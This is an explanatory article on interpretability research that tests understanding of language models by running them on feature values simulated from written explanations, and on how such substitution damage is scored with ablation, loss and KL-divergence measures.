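# Replacing a neural network's features with simulated ones as a test of understanding

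## What the test is and where the idea comes from

Replacing a neural network's features with simulated ones tests whether people understand how the network works internally. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing the input. Researchers write a short explanation of when each feature is active. A person or language model, called the simulator, uses the explanation to predict the feature's value on new text. The researchers then run the network with the predicted values in place of the real ones and measure how much worse it performs.

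In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for single neurons, the units whose values make up an activation vector. Leo Gao, a member of the team, found a neuron that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose a reader must predict this neuron's value on new text using only the explanation "active on the word 'stop'". The reader correctly predicts a high value at "stop" in "please don't stop singing", but also predicts one in "she waited at the bus stop", where the neuron is inactive. If the network then runs with the reader's predictions in place of the neuron's real values, it processes the first sentence much as before. In the second, the later parts of the network receive a signal that belongs to "don't stop", which may change the prediction of the next word.

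*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an explanation that covers every "stop" got a high score in the 2023 work, because the scoring depended mostly on passages where the neuron is active. When a network has to run on the predictions, mistakes in all the other passages hurt its performance too.

### Layers, latents and two kinds of dictionary

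A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard design step by step. In this design, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, or MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so if h is the vector that reaches the MLP, the vector that leaves is h + MLP(h). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. This whole process is called a forward pass.

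Single neurons are the obvious units to explain, but most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A one-line explanation of such a neuron will either be wrong or have to list unrelated things. Neurons are probably polysemantic because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features.

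A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder rebuilds h from z:

z = ReLU(W(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here W and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. A latent's row in W determines when it is active, and its column in D is the direction it adds to the reconstructed vector when active. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the latents, weighted by λ. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from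 GPT-4.

A transcoder has nearly the same equations and a different target. It takes the vector that goes into an MLP and has to predict what comes out:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

MLP(h) ≈ Dz + c

A transcoder approximates an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP, whereas an SAE can only reconstruct an activation that the network has already computed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes this as the difference between approximating a computation and reconstructing a representation. The transcoder's task is harder because its input doesn't include the output it has to produce. Even so, on an artificial network whose true features were known in advance, transcoders recovered them better than SAEs in every configuration.

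Some latents are very easy to explain. Dunefsky and colleagues took a transcoder latent from the first layer of the small model GPT-2 and used the weights alone to calculate which tokens would raise its value most. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames and most of them Polish. The test can hardly succeed on latents that nobody can describe, so it is relevant whether transcoder latents are generally easier to explain than SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind, the same researchers judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable, a difference too small to show that either kind is easier to explain.

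Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer gap with automated scoring. They gave a language model the explanation of a latent and asked it which passages activate that latent. On the model Pythia 410M it scored 83.8% for transcoder latents and 72.7% for SAE latents; on Gemma 2 2B the figures were 79.6% and 75.8%. Their transcoders had an additional term, a plain linear map V from input to output that they call a skip connection:

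MLP(h) ≈ D·TopK(Wh + b) + Vh + c

The skip connection made the approximation more accurate and did not lower the explanation scores. But if an experimenter replaces only the latents in the substitution test, the term Vh still uses the true activations, and nobody has explained that term.

### The general form

Write x for the text, z(x) for the latents that the encoder computes during the forward pass on that text, E for the whole set of explanations, and s(E, x) for the simulator's predictions. In the ordinary run the decoder receives z(x). In the substitution test it receives s(E, x), so that the rest of the network gets

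D·s(E, x) + c

in place of D·z(x) + c. The decoder stays as it was, and so does every other part of the network. The experimenter compares the two runs, usually by the probability that each gives to the token that really comes next.

The decoder uses only each latent's value. If the explanations specify when each latent is active and how strongly, and the simulator applies them correctly, then s(E, x) equals z(x) and the network behaves exactly as it would with the original latent values. EleutherAI, a research group that has done much of the work on this test, splits the simulator's job into three parts that can fail separately: identifying the active latents, predicting no activation for the inactive ones, and getting the values of the active ones right. The group's researchers credit Bricken with suggesting earlier that a simulator built for scoring explanations could also replace the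 SAE.

Gao and colleagues reached the same measurement by asking how much performance a model would lose if it ran only on the parts that people can interpret. The usual measurements of reconstruction and explanation quality don't answer this separately. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with latents that nobody understands, and well-explained latents may carry little of what the model does. Simulating the latents and then measuring the model's loss tests both at once. It also sensibly weights each simulation error, such as a false alarm on "bus stop", by how much it disturbs the output.

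The simulator is at a disadvantage because the encoder reads h, which already holds the results of all the earlier layers, while the simulator has only the words and the explanations. It must work out again anything the earlier layers computed about the text.

A bad result is harder to interpret than a good one because the explanation may be incomplete, the simulator may have misapplied a good explanation, or the latent may follow a pattern that people can recognise but cannot put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2026) allow for this last possibility in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, where they count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from those that do not, with or without a verbal explanation. They also compare the substitution test to concept bottleneck models, which learn human-readable concepts during training. In the substitution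 test, the concepts come afterwards and have to fit an existing network.

A perfect result would show that people can say when each latent is active. It would not explain why adding a certain direction to the residual stream affects the next layers as it does, and the decoder's columns remain lists of numbers throughout the test.

### Microscope AI and imitative generalisation

People wanted to replace the inside of a network with something they could read before this particular test existed. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the views of Olah, who then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, including a proposal called "microscope AI". Under this proposal, people would train a network to predict data, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, instead of building systems that act in the world. Hubinger gives the example of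 Google Translate, where a microscope would give people access to the program's linguistic knowledge as well as its translations.

For this to work, interpretability would have to turn a network into code that people can follow, like a compiler running in reverse. Olah thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel but would be faithful to the network. He also agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act, and he had more hope for other uses of interpretability, above all checking a system before its release.

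In the comments under Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant identical behaviour or only a match in the important respects. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that an interpretable network should be able to act as a "drop-in replacement" for the original with "no impact on final accuracy", and added that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations. This is very nearly the substitution test, with a strict standard for passing. Goh and Nick Cammarata, whom Olah credits with the term "microscope AI", both later worked on the 2023 neuron explanations.

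Daniel Filan, in a later review of the post, was not convinced. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and people had learned new openings by watching them play, but Filan knew of no go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside them. Filan also objected more generally that a system may well use simple concepts that are hard to find. Human concepts are easy for humans to understand, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain.

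Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explained a related proposal by Paul Christiano that does away with the extraction step and searches for the readable object directly. In Barnes's example, people have a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow, and want to label a second set in which some huskies stand on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". That rule fits the first set perfectly and fails on the second. Imitative generalisation looks instead for a text t, a set of written instructions, that maximises

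log P(t) + Σ log P(label | photo, t)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second adds up, over the labelled photos, how probable the correct label seems to someone who follows them. Both rules about huskies do equally well on the second term, but people find "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" far more plausible than a rule about white pixels. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the new photos. In practice, models that imitate people would make most of these judgements.

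Barnes acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that text may be unable to express everything a network has learned. A full description of what a vision model has learned about images would be enormously long, and it is even less clear how to write instructions about protein folding. One alternative was to keep the network and annotate its parts, with labels such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But annotations can be wrong, and someone who labels the snow detector as a husky detector will do just as well on the first set of photos. Barnes hoped that people would notice how implausible it is for a husky detector to respond to snow and not to ears or fur. The substitution test checks the label more mechanically. A simulator that follows the husky label would predict a low value for an empty snowfield, where the real value is high. If the network relies on that value, substituting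 the prediction will change its output.

Barnes considered it an open question, for both proposals, whether a given network has a complete and readable counterpart. Paulo and Belrose (2025) name both as forerunners of their experiment in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, which replaced a transcoder's encoder with a language model. The result was about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. Their long-term aim was to rewrite every feedforward layer this way, but they attempted only one layer of a small model. That is far more modest than a microscope, and it has the advantage that any failure can be measured.

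An explanation can stand in for a network at several levels. A simulator can predict the activations of one unit, and the experimenter compares them with the real ones while the network runs as usual. It can also supply the latents of a whole layer, and the network then runs on these simulated values. Or it can predict the model's final output, using an explanation of the model's behaviour and changing nothing in the network.

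## Predicting one unit's activations from an explanation

OpenAI ran the first large experiment on single units in 2023. Bills and colleagues set out to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, or 307,200 in all. That is far too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-4 to write and test the explanations.

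### From examples to a score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) describes the first step. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's value at every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest values, with each token listed next to its value, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

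In a second call, GPT-4 acted as the simulator. It received the explanation and some new excerpts, without the true values, and predicted the neuron's value at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. The usual test set held five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones, because neurons are active so rarely that a few random excerpts might show no activity at all.

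Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on this work, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Scores were even lower in later layers, and dropped sharply when OpenAI explained models larger than GPT-2 XL. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation raised scores somewhat.

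The team got much higher scores by explaining directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the process. In layer 10 the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718. But this procedure selects directions that are easy to explain, and those may not have much effect on what the network computes.

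OpenAI's contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and people were also better simulators. Some of the low scores therefore came from GPT-4's limits as an explainer and simulator, not from the neurons. Because GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated neurons from them, an explanation might have scored well even if its wording meant little to a person. People preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which is evidence against this.

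People can also rate explanations too generously, since an explanation can look right next to the examples it came from and still predict activations poorly on new text. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, on neurons whose original explanations had scored above 0.35. GPT-4's new explanations scored 0.23 on average. Five of the researchers rated explanations for neurons from the same group while looking at the neurons' recorded activations, and gave GPT-4's an average of 4.4 out of 5.

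### Running the network on one simulated neuron

Correlation was the cheaper of two scores. The other, the ablation score, was the first substitution test on single neurons. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL with simulated values for one neuron and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They compared this with the effect of fixing the neuron at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

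Here m(x) is the unaltered model's next-token probabilities on text x. The expression n = s(x) means that neuron n takes its simulated values, and n = μ means that it takes its average value. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over texts, and the divergence is also averaged over the tokens in each text. A simulation scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it changes these probabilities as much as using the average value does, and below 0 if it changes them more.

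Simulated values must have the right scale before they can replace real activations, and correlation does not measure scale. OpenAI rescaled the simulated values, using the correlation between predicted and true values to decide how much to adjust them.

A rough calculation shows how the two scores relate. If the correlation is ρ and the experimenter has rescaled the predictions as well as possible, the remaining squared error is (1 − ρ²) times the squared error from using the average. For small disturbances, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so the ablation score should be close to ρ². A correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.25, and layer 10's average of 0.147 gives about 0.02. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that most of OpenAI's explanations did score very close to 0 when the test used only random text.

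Oikarinen and Weng applied both scores to image classifiers. Their simulator was SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image. They calibrated it on labelled photographs so that its output approximates P(c | x), the probability that concept c is present in image x. An explanation in their method is a weighted list of concepts, and the simulated value is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

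An ordinary one-phrase explanation such as "dog" is the single-term case. A different SigLIP model helped choose the concepts, to reduce the chance that the explainer and the simulator would make the same mistake. The simulator processes each image only once and can then test any explanation on it, which made it possible to use 10,000 test images per neuron, where OpenAI had used about ten excerpts.

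They had good reason to use lists because the images that activate a neuron most can show only part of what it responds to. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the top 100 images out of 50,000 account for only 1.5% of a neuron's effect on the network's performance. One neuron responds to snow and skiing at its highest values and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

The table compares their lists with the single descriptions that three earlier methods give each neuron. The figures are averages over the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng measured the change in the classifier's cross-entropy loss instead of the divergence. Small changes in loss scale with the error, not its square, so the expected score here is 1 − √(1 − ρ²), shown in the last column.

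| Method | Correlation | Ablation score | Expected from the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Concept list from dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Concept list from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

The fit is close for the two better methods. For the others, the true score is higher, probably because a few well-explained neurons raise the average of the squares more than they raise the average correlation. Even the best method avoids only about 7% of the damage caused by substituting the average value. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that better explanations or a better simulator would help, but suspect that most of the difficulty comes from the neurons, which may have no simple explanation.

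### Why "the word stop" scores well

The correlation depends heavily on the text in the test set. Suppose the neuron that is active at "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop" has a value of 10 there and 0 everywhere else. The simulator has only the explanation "the word 'stop'" and predicts 10 at every "stop". The test set has five high-activation excerpts, each containing "don't stop" once, and five random excerpts. Each excerpt is 64 tokens long, for a total of 640. If "stop" does not occur in the random excerpts, every prediction is correct and the correlation is 1. If one of them mentions a bus stop, the simulator makes one mistake and the correlation is still 0.91.

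Suppose a long stretch of ordinary text contains "stop" 100 times, ten of them after "don't" or "can't". The simulator is right at ten of these tokens and wrong at 90, and the correlation drops to 0.32. Without rescaling, a substitution test would feed the network a false signal at 90 tokens. Fixing the neuron at its average, which is almost 0 and requires no explanation, would do less harm because it would disturb the network noticeably at only ten tokens. Rescaling shrinks each prediction from 10 to 1, which prevents most of the harm but also removes most of the correct signal.

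*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the test can reveal this only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If "2001" occurs in 1% of excerpts, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

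### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues then checked how often such mistakes occur. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6% of OpenAI's explanations.

In what the researchers call the observational mode, they treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. To test whether an explanation was too broad, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each one into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To test whether it was too narrow, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

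The explanations had a precision of 0.64, so neurons were inactive on about a third of the examples where the explanations predicted activity. Their recall was 0.50, so they missed half of the examples on which neurons were active. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but inactive on "Thursday" in one about grocery shopping. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

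The audit was somewhat strict because it counted any value above zero as active, so an explanation that correctly described the strong activations would lose recall for leaving out the faint ones. Still, OpenAI's explanations scored 0.56 on the combined measure of precision and recall, while random pairings of neurons and explanations scored 0, so the explanations contain real information. More worryingly, this measure had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score. All 300 GPT-4 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but among the best explanations, a higher score evidently did not indicate a more accurate explanation.

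In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether the network uses the neuron for the concept in the explanation. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran this prompt but gave the neuron the value it has in "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They used similar tasks for unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities.

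They never found a task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer in this way. They also swapped groups of neurons. On most tasks, choosing the neurons whose explanations best fitted the concept worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. Choosing neurons by their measured activity on the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

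This test differs from substitution. Huang and colleagues inserted a real value from another input, without a simulator, and used the explanation only to choose which neurons to change. A neuron can fail this test because its explanation is wrong, but it can also fail with a perfect explanation if the network spreads the year over hundreds of neurons and no single one matters much.

The audit also found explanations that nobody could apply with confidence. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. This would remove the ambiguity, but readers would have to learn the language.

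### Detection and fuzzing

Most researchers now score explanations of SAE latents with measures based on precision and recall. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation should mainly distinguish active contexts from inactive ones. An SAE latent is zero nearly everywhere, so a simulator would already capture most of its variation by predicting its average active value where it is active and zero elsewhere.

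Their detection score uses the same task as the comparison of transcoders with SAEs, in which a language model reads an explanation and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In their main experiments, they used 100 passages that activated each latent, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that did not. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones, so an explanation that mentions only "don't stop" scores lower if the latent also activates on "can't stop".

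The fuzzing score checks individual tokens. The experimenters mark some tokens in each passage, either those on which the latent is active or others chosen at random, and the language model judges whether the marks are in the right place. An explanation that identifies the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. In an early version of the work, EleutherAI found that the scoring model mostly failed to recognise wrongly marked passages.

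Both scores are much cheaper than simulation because the model gives one answer per passage instead of a value for every token. With Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents and token-by-token simulation about $18,700, though anyone with access to the simulator's token probabilities can use a faster method. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against the text. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the cheaper scores predict human ratings about as well as simulation does.

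Detection doesn't solve the "stop" problem, however. Random passages seldom contain "stop", so the over-broad explanation correctly rules out nearly all the inactive ones. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples test precision only weakly and began looking for counterexamples among passages that activate similar latents.

The even mix of passages also hides how much false positives matter. Activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the total for a typical latent. A scorer that wrongly marks 5% of inactive passages as active still does well on a set of 100 activating and 100 inactive passages. In ordinary text, its false positives would outnumber the real activations by at least 500 to one, and in a substitution test each would put a false activation into the network.

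The choice of examples for the explainer involves a trade-off between specificity and sensitivity (recall). Explanations based only on the strongest activations give fewer false alarms but miss more of the weak activations, while explanations based on the full range tend to be too broad.

Some latents have a simple description that is almost useless to a simulator. EleutherAI describes one that is active on various function words and punctuation marks and makes "her" and "she" more likely as the next word. "Promotes feminine pronouns" explains its effect well, but to predict where it is active, the simulator has to work out where the network would predict such a pronoun. Paulo and colleagues devised a separate score for explanations of this kind, based on how changing the latent affects the model's output. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this score than the rest.

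### People as simulators

Before OpenAI used GPT-4 to predict units' activity, researchers had asked people to do this for units in image networks. Some of the explanations they gave people were photographs that activate the unit strongly, and others were feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as much as possible. Participants studied these pictures and then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

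*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better...* (2020) reports that people predicted a unit's activations better from ordinary photographs than from images designed to show what the unit detects.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) used a more demanding task. If people know why a unit responds to a photograph of a dog, they should be able to predict what happens to its activation when something covers the dog's head. Participants were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations, but they were right 60% of the time even without any pictures. The visualisations also had no substantial advantage over simpler pictures.

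*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to understand, as they might be if their extra units let them give each feature its own. It found no practically relevant differences in interpretability between any of the models it compared. Oikarinen and Weng cite another finding from the same work, that people often understand a unit's very highest activations but quickly have trouble with the rest of its range, which a substitution test also needs.

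Few experiments have asked people to do everything GPT-4 does as a simulator, because it takes a very large number of judgements. *Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, introduces a method that selects the images most informative about an explanation and combines several people's ratings in a way that allows for their mistakes. Together these steps make it about 40 times cheaper to estimate the correlation between an explanation and a neuron over the neuron's full range of activations.

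For SAE latents in language models, *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a simpler experiment with hard counterexamples. Three people each read explanations of 50 latents and, for each latent, chose between a text that activates it strongly and a similar text that doesn't activate it at all. They chose correctly more often with explanations from the paper's own method than with those from the other methods tested. Better explanations therefore help people make a choice that the word "stop" alone would not settle. But one of the two texts was always right, and a simulator in a running network has to predict the activation on every token without that help.

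### Explanations in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in an old model. Scores have improved since then, partly because the units are better. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random SAE latents and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations on new text. It predicted the latents' activations significantly better.

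Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations of about the same quality as a person's, although their human comparison was small. Newer methods do more than summarise a list of examples. In *SAGE* (2025), agents running on GPT-5 start from four candidate explanations, design texts to test them, and revise them based on how the latent responds. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write an explanation from a latent's decoder direction alone. The best version's explanations agreed with existing ones for a little over half of a broad sample of latents. That is impressive given how little information it had, but the existing explanations may themselves be wrong.

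Correlation remains in use, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as the measure of how faithful an explanation is. Other tests have become harder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models from different companies judge each other's explanations. The counterexamples include texts that activate a latent with a similar decoder direction. Such texts reveal the flaws in an explanation like "the word 'stop'".

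*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that a low score may come from an inaccurate explanation or from a latent that fails to respond to text it should respond to. The paper therefore leaves out the explanation and measures how often the latent is active on new texts that closely resemble its known examples. Intruder tests, in which a judge has to spot the text that doesn't belong, also don't use an explanation.

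Simulation scores depend so much on how researchers obtain them that it is hard to say how far they have risen. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents from two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. On the small model Pythia-160M, average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 across four collections of text. These are far above the 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, but the model, the units and the test text all differ, so the comparison shows only the general direction of change.

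The scores of individual latents were much less stable than the averages. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents, where 1 means all of it and values around 0 mean none. For simulation scores, this measure was 0.86 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on the larger model Apertus-8B when they reworded the explanations and kept the test examples fixed. It was −0.02 and −0.05 when they drew a new random sample of activating examples from the same text. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained latents from one sample can expect a largely different ten from the next.

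## Measuring the damage when activations are replaced

A substitution test shows how much the simulator's mistakes affect the network, which even a stable explanation score doesn't. But researchers measure the difference between the ordinary and altered runs in several ways, and the same substitute can look nearly perfect by one measure and poor by another.

### Loss and KL divergence

The simplest measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, averaged over many tokens. At each token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the unaltered model gives that token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If replacing the activations lowers the probability to 0.25, the loss rises to 1.39.

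The loss depends only on the true next token. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two runs' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the clean model's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the probability after the replacement. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose both runs give the true token a probability of 0.3, but the clean model gives 0.6 to "river" and the altered model gives 0.6 to "teapot". The loss is the same in both runs, but the KL divergence is large.

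If the true tokens occurred exactly as often as the clean model predicts, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. Real text doesn't follow the model's predictions exactly, so the two measures can disagree. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a new kind of SAE lowered the model's loss when its reconstructions replaced the activations, yet its KL divergence was more than four times that of an ordinary TopK SAE. The paper attributes the lower loss to the reconstruction leaving out a part of the activation that doesn't help with prediction, which shifts probability towards the correct token. KL divergence is the better measure for a substitution test, because the test is meant to check whether the explained network behaves like the original, including where the original is wrong.

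### Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

It is hard to judge whether a rise in loss of 0.2 is large without something to compare it with. Most papers compare it with the damage from ablation:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − substituted loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

A score of 1 means the replacement does no damage, and 0 means it does as much damage as ablation, as with OpenAI's ablation score for single neurons. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The experimenter runs 1,000 passages of 128 tokens through the model three times: with the model unaltered, with one layer's activation vector set to zero (zero ablation), and with the SAE's reconstruction in place of that vector. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for SAEs, also uses zero ablation.

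Setting activations to zero can severely damage a model. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues published the losses behind their scores for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Setting the output of the layer 27 MLP to zero raised the loss from 2.54 to 26.11, far above the 12.45 of a model that gives every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability. Replacing the output with one SAE's reconstruction gave a loss of 3.71. That is still much worse than 2.54, but the SAE scored 95% because the score measures how much of the increase caused by zero ablation is avoided.

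Average ablation would probably do less harm here. An MLP's output can contain a large part that is nearly the same on every token, and the rest of the network relies on it. Zero ablation removes that constant part together with all the information about the text, whereas average ablation removes only the information. Suppose, purely for illustration, that average ablation gave a loss of 4.00. The same SAE would then have these two scores:

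| Baseline | Clean loss | Loss with the SAE | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.54 | 3.71 | 26.11 | 95% |
| Average (assumed) | 2.54 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 20% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used zero ablation but thought using the average was better justified. With an average baseline, an SAE's score falls towards zero as its latents stop being active, but with a zero baseline it stays positive. OpenAI's score already used the average. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that readers can't compare scores that use different baselines.

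Average ablation can also fail as a baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing the attention part of layer 27 with its average value lowered Gemma's loss, apparently because the text they used differed from Gemma's training text. Some of their SAEs for this part scored above 120% against zero ablation. Against average ablation, the score would be meaningless because its denominator would be negative.

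Dividing by the ablation damage also makes it hard to compare SAEs at different places in a network. In layer 13 of Gemma-7B, an SAE for the MLP's output raised the loss by 0.011 and scored 76%, while an SAE for the residual stream raised it by 0.106 and scored 99.6%. Ranking the two by the rise in loss correctly puts the MLP SAE first. The scores reverse that order because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed and raises the loss to 30.36, while zeroing the MLP's output raises it only to 2.59.

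In the residual stream, scores are likely to be high even when the baseline replaces every token's activation with the same average vector (average ablation). No information about the text gets past that layer, so the model can do little better than predict common tokens everywhere, and any SAE that transmits some information about the text will score well by comparison. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs for four models with about a billion parameters each. Relative to average ablation, these SAEs recovered a mean of 96.3% of the loss, but the KL divergence was 0.274, which corresponds to a substantial rise in loss.

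The score also doesn't distinguish well between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values between 0.979 and 0.997 for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 107 to 1,924 active latents per token. An SAE with a hundredth of the usual training budget still scored 0.995.

### How much training the damage is worth

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale: the compute needed to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. For their SAE with 16 million latents, this was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. Inserting the SAE into the residual stream at one layer therefore raised the loss as much as cutting the training compute by 90% would. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation.

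The two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later on. Each further tenfold increase in compute brings a small improvement, although that improvement may include most of what makes the larger model useful. Imagine a model with a loss of 2.00, and suppose that loss depends on compute C as

L(C) = 2.00 × (C / C₀)^−0.05

where C₀ is the compute that the model really used. Setting the ablated loss to 15.56 makes this invented example match Gao and colleagues' two figures. That value is realistic, since zeroing the residual stream gave losses between 10.5 and 30.4 in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' measurements.

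| Share of training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.24 | 98.2% |
| 1% | 2.52 | 96.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.83 | 93.9% |

A model trained with a thousandth of the compute would score almost 94%. On a linear scale, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 covers the difference between a destroyed model and a very weak one, so the differences that matter for a modern model all fall in the last few percentage points.

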